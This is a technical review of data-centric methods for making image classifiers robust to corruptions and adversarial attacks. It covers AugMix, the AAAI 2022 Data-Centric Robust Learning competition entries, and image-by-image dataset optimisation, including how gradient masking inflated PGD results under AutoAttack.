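AugMix, a popular method for resisting corruptions, depends heavily on variety. It applies several chains of simple random operations to the same picture and blends the results, using weights that add up to one (*AugMix*, 2019). A single long chain can degrade a picture until it no longer looks like a real photograph. Blending limits the damage and still allows many versions.

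AugMix also changes the loss. The network makes predictions p₀, p₁ and p₂ for the original and two altered versions, and training adds a penalty proportional to

⅓ [ KL(p₀‖m) + KL(p₁‖m) + KL(p₂‖m) ]

where m is the average of the three predictions and KL measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty is zero when the predictions agree.

A rewritten dataset can store the blended pictures but not this penalty, which requires a different loss and three versions of each picture in the same training step. Omitting the penalty may make little difference. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) reports that the penalty did not significantly improve corruption robustness, although it tripled the number of images in training.

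The lack of variety is probably more serious. *AugMix* gives memorising fixed augmentations as a common reason why networks fail on corrupted pictures. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) recommends densely filling the region around each original with altered versions, and argues that the network is then likely to withstand changes it has not seen. A fixed dataset has room for only one version in each region.

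Even so, replacing each picture with one stored view gave about a third of the gain from unlimited fresh views when Geiping and colleagues tested AugMix on CIFAR-10 pictures, which were processed slightly differently from those in CINIC-10. The exchange rate was 1.77 with one stored view per picture, 3.10 with eight and 3.31 with fresh views.

Stored alterations can also work well for most distortions but much less well for one. *SERUM* (2026) trained a detector for hidden watermarks in generated images. With stored alterations alone, the detector found at least 97% of watermarks after every kind of distortion except rotation, where it found 79.72%. Adding four fresh alterations at each training step raised the detection rate after rotation to 99.34%. It also increased training time from 2.6 to 9.5 hours, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation.

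### Is the distinction artificial?

A critic can object that on-the-fly augmentation already satisfies a limit on stored examples because it stores nothing extra. In the 16-condition example, a training program could choose a condition at random each time it loaded a picture. After 100 passes, the chance that a given picture had never appeared in a given condition would be (15/16)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.16%. The network would have trained on about 99.8% of the 800,000 combinations while the disk held only 50,000 pictures.

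The objection is correct about storage. A limit on stored examples restricts variety only if the rules also limit what the training program may do to them. The formal problem does this by requiring standard training on the examples as given. In practice, ordinary training on CIFAR-10 often includes random flips and crops, so a fixed dataset of 50,000 pictures can produce millions of distinct inputs. Two datasets are comparable only if training applies the same on-the-fly transformations to both.

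On-the-fly augmentation cannot easily replace stored examples when the alterations take a lot of computation. Zhong and colleagues run 300 attack iterations against a group of five networks for each adversarial picture. Doing this once for each of 50,000 pictures is feasible, but repeating it for all 5 million inputs in a 100-pass run would take 100 times as much computation. Adding fog or noise takes little computation, so a designer who controls the training program has little reason to settle for one stored version of each foggy or noisy picture.

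Stored alterations sometimes work about as well as fresh ones. *A Data-Centric Approach to 3D Semantic Segmentation of Railway Scenes* (2025) pasted people into 3D scans of railways, either during training or in advance. Pasting during training gave the best overall score, but pasting in advance gained slightly more at distances of 80 to 100 metres (13.5 points compared with 12.6).

### When the number of examples matters in practice

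Storage is rarely a good reason to fix the sample count for small images. An uncompressed CIFAR-10 image takes up 3,072 bytes, so 50,000 of them need about 154 megabytes and 800,000 need about 2.5 gigabytes. The difference matters more for large images, video or datasets that many people download. If the alterations are quick to compute, someone sharing the dataset can avoid the extra size by distributing the originals with a short program that makes the alterations. Recreating adversarial perturbations would also require the attacked networks and a lot of computing time.

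Storing quick alterations in advance also doesn't save much time. *An Empirical Study of Data-Loading Bottlenecks (and Non-Bottlenecks) in Robotic Imitation Learning* (Jain, Gupta and Garg, 2026) measured how long a training program waits for data, as a percentage of the time it spends updating the model. Cropping images and changing their colours during training raised this from 1.13% to 1.29% with one data loader and from 1.23% to 1.49% with another. The program prepares the next batch while the processor works on the current one, so the extra work causes almost no delay.

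Labelling costs limit the number of original pictures more than the number of altered copies, because a copy normally keeps its original's label at no extra cost. *ActiveAugment* (2026) studies medical images, which are expensive to annotate, with budgets of 10 to 800 labelled pictures. It uses augmentation to double each batch from 16 pictures to 32. Labelling costs justify a limit on stored copies only if an expert has to check each copy, for instance because the alteration might hide a tumour.

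A fixed count matters most when someone else controls the training code. A competition entrant or a customer of a training service may be able to supply a dataset but not to change how the program loads it. If the program makes a set number of passes over the data, a dataset 16 times as large takes 16 times as many steps, so limiting the number of examples limits the computation.

On-the-fly alterations can cause problems even for people who can change the code. *On-the-Fly Data Augmentation for Brain Tumor Segmentation* (2025) added them to nnU-Net, a program that chooses many of its own training settings. Those settings, including the batch size and the number of passes, did not account for the new alterations, and the paper concludes that the settings should have been retuned.

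For a researcher who controls the whole process, a fixed sample count is mainly an experimental control. It works only if training uses the same batch size, number of passes and on-the-fly transformations for both datasets. Both networks then take the same number of gradient steps, and neither is trained on more varied data just because its dataset is larger.

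## A competition to improve 50,000 images

Alibaba Group and Tsinghua University ran a public competition, Data-Centric Robust Learning, for a workshop at the AAAI 2022 conference. It tested how much robustness a designer can gain without adding examples. As in Andrew Ng's 2021 competition, the networks were fixed and entrants could edit the data. However, the organisers scored the trained networks on attacked and corrupted pictures as well as clean ones, and they capped each dataset at 50,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. The competition drew 3,691 entrants.

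### Rules and scoring

Under the AAAI rules, an entry consisted of the images, a vector of class weights as the label for each image, and training settings for each network. Entrants chose the optimiser, the learning rate, the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and the number of passes through the data. If two entries had the same score, the one with fewer images won.

Stage one used two common image networks, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, and a hidden test set. The top 50 entrants went on to stage two, which had a new hidden test set and two different networks, WideResNet and PreActResNet18. According to the rules, images and labels were final after stage one, so entrants could then change only the training settings. This would make stage two a good test of whether a dataset works on networks it wasn't designed for.

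The competition may not have worked quite like this. Under the rules, the organisers would train the networks, but Zhong and colleagues, who came third in stage one and fourth in stage two, write that they trained the networks themselves and submitted them. Wang and Fang describe the winning entry in *Data-Centric Robust Learning on ML Models*, and their instructions for generating the images begin by setting up a software environment called "stage2". This suggests that entrants could still change their data in stage two, and so could have tuned it to the new networks.

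*Towards Efficient Data-Centric Robust Machine Learning with Noise-based Augmentation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the official test set as a mixture of clean images, 18 types of corruption and three kinds of adversarial attack. The organisers computed each attack against several networks at once. Zhong and colleagues report that 4.55% of the images in stage two were clean, or one in 22. This would be the proportion if the clean images, each corruption and each attack had equal shares. If so, about 82% of the test images were corrupted and 14% were adversarial.

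The sources differ on how the score combined these groups. The rules describe it as the classification rate on the test set, averaged over the networks. Zhong and colleagues instead give the score of each network as

R = ⅓ ( ACC_clean + ACC_adv + ACC_cor )

where the three terms are its accuracy on clean, adversarial and corrupted images. In this formula, clean images count for a third of the score. If every test image counts equally, they count for less than 5%, and a designer loses little by neglecting them.

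### How Zhong and colleagues built their dataset

Zhong and colleagues reasoned that a network does best when its training and test pictures come from the same distribution, so a network that will be tested on adversarial and corrupted pictures should train on both. They randomly divided the training pictures into clean, adversarial and corrupted groups.

Because the stored attacks had to suit networks that nobody had trained yet, Zhong and colleagues looked for perturbations that would fool many networks. They attacked five together: ResNet50, WideResNet, DenseNet121, VGG16 and MobileNetV2. For a picture x with correct class y and current perturbation δ, one step of the attack goes as follows:

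1. Apply a random transformation to the perturbed picture, so that the attack does not depend on one exact arrangement of pixels.
2. Run the result through all five networks and average their raw output scores. Call the average score for the correct class z_y.
3. Set the loss to J = −z_y. Raising this loss lowers the score of the correct class, and its gradient does not vanish when the networks are very confident, as the gradient of the usual loss can.
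4. Add the new gradient, scaled to a standard size, to a running total of earlier ones: g ← μ·g + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁. The constant μ sets how much the earlier gradients count. This momentum keeps the attack moving in a steady direction.
5. Blur the total with a Gaussian filter W, which removes fine detail specific to particular networks, and update the perturbation: δ ← Π( δ + α · sign(W ∗ g) ).

The projection Π works as in ordinary PGD. Zhong and colleagues ran 300 steps with an ℓ∞ radius of eight brightness levels and a step size of two. They also computed an ℓ2 perturbation with a radius of 1.0, using the gradient scaled to unit length instead of its sign. They added the two perturbations to get more varied patterns. The sum can exceed both limits. An ℓ∞ perturbation of eight levels can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, so the ℓ2 length of the sum can reach 2.74.

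Each picture in the corrupted group received one of 14 corruptions at random, such as rain, snow, frost, Gaussian noise or elastic distortion.

The ratio that worked best in the competition was 0:1:4 for clean, adversarial and corrupted images, so a full set of 50,000 had no clean images, 10,000 adversarial ones and 40,000 corrupted ones (about 2,860 for each corruption). Zhong and colleagues justify leaving out clean images by saying that the test set contained few of them and that altered images still carry some information about what clean ones look like. The first reason makes sense only if every test image counts equally, but in their formula clean accuracy is a third of the score.

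### Scores and the six-network comparison

In stage one, their dataset beat the baseline dataset by 23.7 points, scoring 98.96 against 75.23. In stage two, despite the new networks and test images, it still beat the baseline by 21.9 points, scoring 85.19 against 63.31.

The organisers later released the hidden test sets. Zhong and colleagues then trained six networks, once on the original data and once on their optimised data, and tested them all on the stage-two images. Each cell below gives the percentage with the original data, then with the optimised data.

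| Network | Clean | Adversarial | Corrupted | Score R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 98.64 → 92.75 | 32.73 → 60.52 | 55.12 → 83.36 | 62.16 → 78.88 |
| WideResNet | 99.28 → 96.30 | 34.28 → 62.42 | 61.32 → 89.58 | 64.96 → 82.77 |
| PreActResNet18 | 98.66 → 93.30 | 33.75 → 58.34 | 62.78 → 83.93 | 65.06 → 78.52 |
| DenseNet121 | 98.63 → 95.04 | 31.84 → 61.50 | 56.71 → 85.54 | 62.39 → 80.69 |
| VGG16 | 98.66 → 94.94 | 37.17 → 58.86 | 64.17 → 86.93 | 66.67 → 80.24 |
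| MobileNetV2 | 90.91 → 84.74 | 43.25 → 46.99 | 56.67 → 72.58 | 63.61 → 68.10 |

Five of the networks gained between 21 and 30 points on both adversarial and corrupted images. One of them, PreActResNet18, gained 24.6 points on adversarial images even though it was not among the five networks that Zhong and colleagues attacked. The dataset can therefore also help networks that were not used to build it.

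Zhong and colleagues conclude that accuracy on adversarial and corrupted images rose by more than 20%, but MobileNetV2 gained only 3.7 points on adversarial images and 15.9 on corrupted ones, although it was one of the attacked networks. MobileNetV2 is designed to be small and may lack the capacity to learn so many kinds of altered image at once. It also had the lowest clean accuracy with either dataset. This is a problem for the claim that a robust dataset works with any network, since small networks are common on phones and other devices with little computing power.

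Clean accuracy fell for every network, by between 3.0 points (WideResNet) and 6.2 points (MobileNetV2). These losses are modest for networks trained without any clean pictures. A designer can reduce them by putting some clean pictures back in the training set, but this makes the networks somewhat less robust.

The table also offers a rough check on how the organisers computed the score. For the two stage-two networks, Zhong and colleagues' formula gives an average gain of 15.6 points. If the test set did have 22 equal parts and every image counted equally, the gain would be 23.6 points, closer to the official 21.9. The official score therefore probably gave most of its weight to corruptions, which suited a dataset with four corrupted pictures for every adversarial one.

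### Simple noise as a competitor

Liu and colleagues came eighth with a much simpler method. They considered soft labels, which spread a label over several classes according to the predictions of a teacher network, but could not find a teacher they trusted for this task. They also rejected rotations and similar transformations, which they thought would do little against digital noise and attacks. This left noise and adversarial perturbations.

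For each option, they altered all 50,000 pictures in the same way and trained both stage-two networks on the result. Their Gaussian noise had a variance of 0.005, which typically changed each value by about 18 brightness levels. Salt-and-pepper noise turned 40% of the pixels black or white. They computed the adversarial perturbations against networks already trained in the standard way, using either 20 steps of PGD or the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step. The accuracies below are averages over the two networks.

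| Training pictures | Clean | Corrupted | Adversarial | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 99.2% | 62.3% | 37.6% | 0.6637 |
| Gaussian noise | 93.7% | 69.8% | 64.7% | 0.7606 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 97.0% | 72.1% | 53.7% | 0.7427 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 80.4% | 52.0% | 79.6% | 0.7064 |
| PGD, 16/255 | 52.4% | 40.7% | 70.7% | 0.5459 |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 42.0% | 27.4% | 31.1% | 0.3350 |

Training with PGD perturbations improved accuracy on adversarial images the most, but reduced it on clean and corrupted images. Gaussian noise had the best overall score because it helped with both corrupted and adversarial images and reduced clean accuracy by only 5.5 points. The overall score gives clean, corrupted and adversarial images equal weight. If the test set had 22 equal parts and every image counted equally, salt-and-pepper noise would score slightly higher than Gaussian noise (about 0.71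 against 0.70), and PGD at 8/255 would score lower than the unmodified data (0.57 against 0.61).

Training on FGSM perturbations gave worse results than training on the unmodified data, even on adversarial test images. Liu and colleagues attribute this to FGSM's single step, which damages the image more visibly than PGD but produces a weaker attack. Label leaking could also contribute, and the PGD results show a possible sign of it. At 16/255, both networks were more accurate on adversarial test images than on clean ones, by 23 points for PreActResNet18 and 13 for WideResNet.

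### Ten mixtures and a learning-rate schedule

Liu and colleagues then built ten mixed datasets of 50,000 pictures. Each had 10,000 pictures with Gaussian noise and 10,000 with salt-and-pepper noise. The remaining 30,000 varied:

- FGSM perturbations at a single radius of 8/255, 12/255 or 16/255 (three datasets);
- PGD perturbations at one of the same radii (three datasets);
- equal parts at all three radii, with either FGSM or PGD (two datasets);
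- 10,000 clean pictures and 10,000 at each of the two smaller radii, with either FGSM or PGD (two datasets).

The mixtures with PGD scored relatively high, and the best used PGD at 8/255. If all 30,000 of its adversarial pictures had that radius, its ratio of clean, adversarial and noisy pictures was 0:3:2. Zhong and colleagues settled on 0:1:4, with a third as many adversarial pictures. The two results may be compatible, because Liu and colleagues never tried a mixture with more than 20,000 noisy pictures and used only two kinds of noise. But there is no sign of a single best mixture, and the right ratio probably depends on the test set and how the score weights it.

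Part of their score had nothing to do with the data. Liu and colleagues lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve and then returned it to its starting value, a schedule known as cosine annealing with warm restarts. At t passes into a cycle of T passes, the learning rate is

γ = γ_min + ½ (γ_max − γ_min)(1 + cos(πt/T))

The learning rate started each cycle at 0.01 and fell towards 0.00001. The first cycle lasted three passes, and each later cycle was twice as long as the last. With the three best mixtures, the restarts improved the score by 2 to 3 points compared with a single cosine curve.

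That effect is large compared with the gaps on the leaderboard. Liu and colleagues report a final score 20.03 points above the baseline. If they mean the stage-two baseline of 63.31, they scored about 83.3, less than two points behind Zhong and colleagues, who came fourth. A better schedule could therefore move an entry several places without any change to its images, so the ranking doesn't depend only on the datasets. But the schedule alone can't explain gains of 20 points or more over the baseline.

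### The winning entry

Wang and Fang won the competition as team Kanra. Like Zhong and colleagues, they combined corruptions with adversarial examples. Their code generates the corrupted images, downloads a trained teacher network, computes adversarial examples against it and merges the two sets. The user sets the merge parameters. Wang and Fang's description of the code includes no scores or mixing ratios.

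The required software includes the AutoAttack and RobustBench packages. RobustBench supplies networks that other researchers have made robust, so the teacher may well have been one of them. If so, some of the winning dataset's quality would come from those researchers' adversarial training, and perhaps from the extra data they used. The rules permitted this, since they invited entrants to draw on other datasets, but such a gain would not show what a designer can achieve with CIFAR-10 alone.

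### Test images in the training data

According to the rules, part of the stage-one test set came from the public CIFAR-10 test set. Although anyone could download those images, the organisers advised entrants not to use them and said they would check the winners' programs.

Zhong and colleagues probably trained on many of CIFAR-10's test pictures. To stay within the limit of 50,000, they removed 10,000 pictures at random from the dataset's full 60,000, both in the competition and in their later experiments. This would leave about 8,300 of the 10,000 test pictures in the training data.

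The clean accuracies in their results fit this explanation. With the original data, WideResNet scored 99.28% and PreActResNet18 scored 98.66%. Yang and colleagues' WideResNet and PreActResNet18, trained on the usual 50,000 pictures, scored 93.85% and 91.68% on the CIFAR-10 test set. If five-sixths of the test pictures were in the training data, and the networks classified all of those correctly and the rest as accurately as Yang and colleagues' networks did, the expected accuracies would be 98.98% and 98.61%, very close to the reported ones. This assumes that the clean test images came from CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues say they did, but Zhong and colleagues note that this was not necessarily so.

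Liu and colleagues say they trained on the standard 50,000 images, yet their networks also scored about 99.2% on clean images. That is hard to explain unless their training and test images overlapped too.

Because of this overlap, the absolute scores overstate performance on new pictures. The gains are somewhat more reliable, because the networks in each comparison had the same advantage, but the overlap may have inflated them too. A network trained on a foggy version of a particular ship should recognise the same ship in snow more easily, and the baseline network was trained on only the clean version. This effect may explain much of the near-perfect score of 98.96 in stage one.

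### How hard the tests were

The organisers computed the adversarial test images in advance and used the same ones for every entry. The competition included only transfer attacks, with no white-box attacks or others adapted to the network under test.

The results with Gaussian noise suggest that the transfer attacks were fairly weak. Random noise contains no information about any network's weaknesses, yet training on it raised accuracy on adversarial images by 27 points. Averaged over WideResNet and PreActResNet18, accuracy was 64.7% with Gaussian noise and 60.4% with Zhong and colleagues' dataset, which included 10,000 optimised perturbations. The training settings differed, so the gap may not mean much, but 300 attack steps against five networks brought no visible advantage on these images. Networks trained on Zhong and colleagues' dataset did much better on corrupted images, with 86.8%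 compared with 69.8%, because the dataset included many more types of corruption.

The PreActResNet18 that Yang and colleagues trained on three times as many stored images suggests what a stronger test might have found. It withstood their transfer attacks, but its accuracy fell to 4.22% under Square Attack after 2,500 queries per picture. The competition entries could have done better because their data were different, but there is no particular reason to expect that. The later journal version, *Data-Centric Robust Training for Defending Against Transfer-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), again claims an advantage over adversarial training only for transfer attacks.

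The corruption test was also easier than it might seem, because entrants knew what kinds of corruption to expect and Zhong and colleagues chose their mixture to resemble the test set. They trained on 14 types of corruption and the test set had 18, so many types probably appeared in both, which Hendrycks and Dietterich's rule is meant to prevent. A gain of 21 to 29 points on mostly familiar corruptions is useful to an engineer who knows which corruptions will occur in use, but it is weaker evidence of robustness in general.

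Still, corruptions and stored attacks each seem to add robustness that the other does not. Yang and colleagues trained a WideResNet with corruptions alone, and it was 89.34% accurate on corrupted pictures but only 20.45% accurate under their strongest transfer attack. With an extended version of their stored attacks and no corruptions, the figures were 80.27% and 89.00%. Combining the two improved both figures, to 91.56% and 95.92%. However, this took 200,000 stored images, four times the competition's limit.

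Zhong and colleagues concede that their improvements are "not comparable to" those of the best model-centric methods. They note that their task was harder than that of most such methods, because their networks had to handle attacks and corruptions together. They also blame the fixed number of samples, and suggest combining better data with better training procedures. A comparison with adversarial training supports their concession. The WideResNet trained on their data classified 62.42% of the fixed adversarial images correctly. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, an adversarially trained WideResNet was more than 82% accurate under every transfer attack, including one that reduced an undefended network's accuracy to about 10%.

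## Datasets optimised image by image, and whether their robustness is real

The competition entrants chose from known alterations, such as noise, snow and stored attacks, and adjusted the mixture. A designer can instead treat every pixel value in every training picture as a variable. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures of 3,072 values each, which gives about 154 million variables. An optimiser adjusts them all to reduce the loss that a network would have under attack after standard training on the pictures.

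Two groups optimised datasets image by image in 2022 and reported very different results. Tsilivis and colleagues found that most of their networks resisted PGD but had almost no accuracy left under AutoAttack at the usual radius of 8/255. Wu and colleagues reported 54.74% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but at a quarter of that radius.

### The nested objective

Let D be the original dataset, with pictures xᵢ and labels yᵢ, and let D′ be the rewritten one, with pictures x′ᵢ and the same labels. Wu and colleagues set out to

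minimise over D′: (1/n) Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L( θ(D′), xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ )

where each δᵢ stays within the perturbation radius and

θ(D′) = arg min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ L( θ, x′ᵢ, yᵢ )

Optimising the pictures involves three nested problems. Standard training fits the network's weights to the rewritten pictures. An attacker then perturbs the original pictures to raise the trained network's loss. The designer adjusts the rewritten pictures to keep the loss small even under this attack. Adversarial training minimises the same kind of loss but changes the weights directly, whereas here the designer can influence them only through the rewritten pictures.

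To improve a pixel by gradient descent, the designer has to know how a small change in it would affect the attacked loss at the end of training. The effect is indirect. The pixel changes a weight update every time the network trains on that picture, and each changed update alters all the later ones. Write θₜ₊₁ = hₜ(θₜ, D′) for one training step and J for the attacked loss at the end. The chain rule gives

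dJ/dD′ = Σₜ (∂J/∂θₜ₊₁) · (∂hₜ/∂D′)

The right-hand factor is the direct effect of the pixels on one update, and the left-hand factor is the effect of that update on the final loss. A program computes the left-hand factor by working backwards from the last step, so it needs the weights from every step. The weights of a ResNet-18, about 11 million of them, take up about 45 megabytes, so saving them at each of 40,000 steps would fill about 1.8 terabytes.

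Another difficulty, besides memory, is that such gradients can change abruptly after a slight change to the training set-up. For this reason, when Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) computed them exactly for ordinary training routines in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, the values were often infinite and generally no use for optimisation.

Tsilivis and colleagues avoid both problems by replacing the network with a model whose training has an exact formula. Wu and colleagues keep the network but treat its training as a single step.

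### adv-KIP: a formula in place of training

The model with an exact formula is kernel regression. A kernel k(x, x̃) is a function that measures how similar two pictures are. Given stored pictures X with labels Y, kernel regression predicts

f(x) = K(x, X)ᵀ K(X, X)⁻¹ Y

K(x, X) lists the similarities between the new picture and each stored one, and K(X, X) is the table of similarities among the stored pictures. Suppose there are two stored pictures, labelled +1 and −1, each with a similarity of 1 to itself and 0 to the other. If a new picture has similarities of 0.8 and 0.3 to them, the prediction is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the model puts it in the positive class. Changing a pixel in a stored picture changes its similarities and so changes the prediction, and the formula shows by how much without a training run.

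Tsilivis and colleagues chose a kernel that imitates neural networks, the neural tangent kernel:

k(x, x̃) = ∇θ f(x) · ∇θ f(x̃)

Two pictures are similar under this kernel if changing the weights to raise the network's output on one also raises it on the other. The kernel changes as an ordinary network trains, but it stays constant for an infinitely wide network with suitable starting weights and a very low learning rate. In that case, the regression formula gives the fully trained network's output.

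Their method, adv-KIP, adapts an earlier algorithm called Kernel Inducing Points, which shrinks datasets while preserving clean accuracy. It works as follows:

1. Draw a starting set of stored pictures from the training data, with equal numbers from each class.
2. Draw a separate batch of original training pictures to stand in for test pictures.
3. Attack this batch with PGD, using the gradients of the kernel classifier that the stored pictures define.
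4. Change the stored pictures, and optionally their labels, by gradient descent so that the classifier does better on the attacked batch.
5. Repeat from step 2 until accuracy under attack stops rising on pictures held out for validation.

The stored set can be smaller than the original. For CIFAR-10, Tsilivis and colleagues used 40,000 pictures, so the similarity table alone has 1.6 billion entries. Deeper kernels take much more computation, and the researchers used only shallow ones.

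The kernel classifiers themselves became much more robust to PGD. On MNIST, with an attack radius of 0.3 on pixel values from 0 to 1, a convolutional kernel with 5,000 optimised digits had a clean accuracy of 96.31% and a robust accuracy of 76.62%. On CIFAR-10, with a radius of 8/255, a kernel for a three-layer fully connected network had a clean accuracy of 60.14% and a robust accuracy of 36.30%. The earlier algorithm, which doesn't include attacks in its objective, gave almost no robustness even against a one-step attack, so optimising the images doesn't help robustness unless the objective includes an attack.

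### The collapse under AutoAttack

Tsilivis and colleagues then trained ordinary networks on the optimised pictures. On CIFAR-10, the simplest network, with three convolutional layers, reached 72.10% clean accuracy and 67.03% under 20-step PGD at 8/255. The same architecture with adversarial training reached 58.07% and 31.49%. Taken at face value, these results mean that standard training on the 40,000 optimised pictures gave more than twice the robust accuracy of adversarial training, and higher clean accuracy.

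Under AutoAttack, the network's accuracy was 0.00%. The adversarially trained one still had 26.18%.

They ran the same test on a second dataset, which they had rebuilt from a robust network's features using the 2019 method of Ilyas and colleagues. Each cell below shows accuracy under PGD, then accuracy under AutoAttack, both at 8/255.

| Network | adv-KIP dataset | 2019 recipe | Adversarial training |
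|---|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional | 67.03% → 0.00% | 52.91% → 0.00% | 31.49% → 26.18% |
| AlexNet | 49.06% → 0.89% | 25.64% → 0.02% | 24.41% → 18.95% |
| VGG11 | 53.18% → 0.27% | 34.64% → 0.40% | 24.88% → 24.09% |
| ResNet20 | 0.20% → 0.00% | 7.35% → 0.00% | 39.17% → 35.35% |

On MNIST, the accuracy of the simple network trained on an adv-KIP dataset fell from 97.17% under PGD to 0.00% under AutoAttack. With adversarial training, accuracy fell from 95.82% to 88.77%.

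The results under PGD already looked suspicious, because the simple network was almost twice as accurate under attack as the kernel classifier for which the optimiser had designed the training images, and it lost only five points between clean and attacked images. ResNet20, by contrast, had almost no accuracy even under PGD. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that it learns different features from the other networks, but have no explanation.

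The simple network kept 66.33% accuracy under the first part of AutoAttack, a version of PGD that uses the ordinary training loss. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 0.03%. An attack with less information did far better than one with more, which is one of the signs of gradient masking. But the other two attacks, which do use gradients, reduced accuracy to 0.00%. An attacker could therefore still use the network's output scores to work out how to change the picture, and only the gradient of the ordinary loss had stopped being useful.

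### Vanishing gradients and overconfidence

Let z₁, z₂, … be the network's raw output scores, p₁, p₂, … the probabilities it computes from them, and y the correct class. Croce and Hein write the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the picture as

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + Σ over i ≠ y of pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ

In an overconfident network, 1 − p_y and the probabilities of all the other classes are close to zero, so every term is also close to zero, even when the scores depend strongly on the picture.

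Suppose a network with three classes gives scores of 4, 1 and 0, the first for the correct class. The probabilities are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, and PGD has a gradient to follow. Multiplying the scores by 50 pushes the probabilities of the two wrong classes below 10⁻⁶⁰. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores both as zero and the gradient disappears.

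Croce and Hein designed a loss that does not depend on this scale. With the scores in descending order z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, z₍₃₎, …, it is

−( z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Scores of 4, 1 and 0 give −(4 − 1)/(4 − 0) = −0.75, and scores of 200, 50 and 0 give the same value. AutoAttack's second version of PGD uses a variant of this loss that targets each of nine wrong classes in turn. It was one of the attacks that reduced the simple network's accuracy to zero.

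Tsilivis and colleagues found that networks trained on either kind of rewritten dataset were extremely confident about nearly every test picture, although the simple network got more than a quarter of them wrong. During training, the loss and its gradient shrank towards zero on the test pictures the network classified correctly and grew on those it got wrong. In adversarial training, by contrast, the loss fell on all the pictures together, and the resulting network was less confident than its accuracy justified.

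Earlier cases of gradient masking mostly came from changes to the network, such as added randomness or steps with no usable gradient. Here the architectures were ordinary and training did not involve generating attacks. Tsilivis and colleagues conclude that data alone can cause gradient masking.

One plausible cause is the design of adv-KIP. It optimises only the loss after a PGD attack, which it can lower by making the classifier robust or by making PGD fail. The average gradient of the kernel classifier did shrink as the optimiser changed the pictures. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the 2019 recipe doesn't involve attacking the classifier that will learn from its pictures, and networks trained on those pictures showed the same overconfidence. Tsilivis and colleagues also tried using Croce and Hein's loss for the attack inside adv-KIP, which should have made the attack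 less likely to fail. The resulting networks still had at most about 2% accuracy under AutoAttack.

Their training method may have contributed. They trained on CIFAR-10 for up to 2,000 passes, without random flips or crops. The simple network's accuracy under PGD began to rise only after about 250 passes, when its training loss had already reached zero. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that this is because their formula describes a network at the end of training. Another possible explanation is that once a network classifies every training picture correctly, further training can lower the loss only by making the scores larger, which weakens PGD. They also chose learning rates and stopping points by accuracy under PGD, which would favour networks with masked gradients over ones that were slightly but genuinely robust.

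Li and colleagues' results support this second reading. They built their own dataset with the 2019 recipe and trained a ResNet-18 on it for 50 passes, using flips and crops as augmentation. At 4/255, its accuracy was 14.35% under PGD and 12.37% under AutoAttack. The small gap means there was little masking, but the network wasn't very robust either. In the experiments of Tsilivis and colleagues, the data probably made masking possible, but long training without augmentation seems to have made it severe.

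### The three-level method of Wu and colleagues

Wu and colleagues start with a copy of the original pictures and a classifier that has already had standard training. For CIFAR-10 the classifier is a ResNet-18. Each round takes a small batch of rewritten pictures together with their originals:

1. Update the classifier with one ordinary gradient step on the rewritten pictures.
2. Attack the original pictures with ten steps of PGD against the updated classifier.
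3. Change every pixel of the rewritten pictures by half a brightness level, in whichever direction lowers the updated classifier's loss on the attacked originals.

The labels never change. The third step is approximate because it accounts only for how the pixels affected the latest update, not the earlier ones. The program therefore doesn't have to save earlier weights.

A short calculation shows what this does to the pictures. Let g be the gradient of the ordinary loss on the rewritten pictures, a the gradient of the loss on the attacked originals, and γ the learning rate. After one step, the attacked loss is approximately

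J(θ − γg) ≈ J(θ) − γ g·a

The third step lowers this by changing the rewritten pictures so that their gradient points in the same direction as a, which makes g·a larger. An ordinary update on these pictures then has a similar effect to an adversarial training update. But a depends on the current weights, and the finished pictures have to work at every stage of a new network's training. The method is most likely to work if the new network starts near the weights that the optimiser used.

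Wu and colleagues tested their datasets under these conditions. They fine-tuned an ordinary classifier instead of training new networks from random weights. All figures below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Pictures used for fine-tuning | ℓ∞ radius 2/255 | ℓ2 radius 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 original | 6.28% (93.23%) | 9.85% (93.23%) |
| 5,000 optimised | 37.69% (83.26%) | 42.61% (81.50%) |
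| 10,000 optimised | 43.87% (86.10%) | 45.54% (82.80%) |
| 50,000 optimised | 54.74% (87.19%) | 59.52% (86.59%) |

At twice these radii, the full-size datasets gave 26.79% for ℓ∞ and 27.35% for ℓ2. They beat simple stored attacks on an ordinary network by 6 to 12.5 points, depending on the radius. Adversarial training still works much better, with Ilyas and colleagues' adversarially trained network scoring 23 and 44 points higher at the two ℓ2 radii. That network was tested with PGD and the datasets with AutoAttack, but this difference is unlikely to explain such large gaps.

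Because AutoAttack includes Square Attack, the masking that Tsilivis and colleagues found cannot explain these scores. PGD did exaggerate the results on Tiny-ImageNet, where robust accuracy at 2/255 was 25.43% under ten-step PGD and 15.71% under AutoAttack, compared with 0.01% for the original data. The gap may be due to some masking, or ten steps may be too few, but some robustness remained under AutoAttack.

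The result for 5,000 pictures is slightly better than the 36.36% that Wu and colleagues measured with the full 2019 dataset. However, the classifier had already trained on all 50,000 original pictures before it trained on the 5,000 optimised ones. The full-size result has the same problem, since the network trains on 50,000 originals and then on 50,000 rewritten pictures. If the rewritten set had to replace the original entirely, there would be no ordinary classifier to start from. So these experiments show that a fixed set of pictures can make an existing network more robust, which is easier than training a robust network from that set alone.

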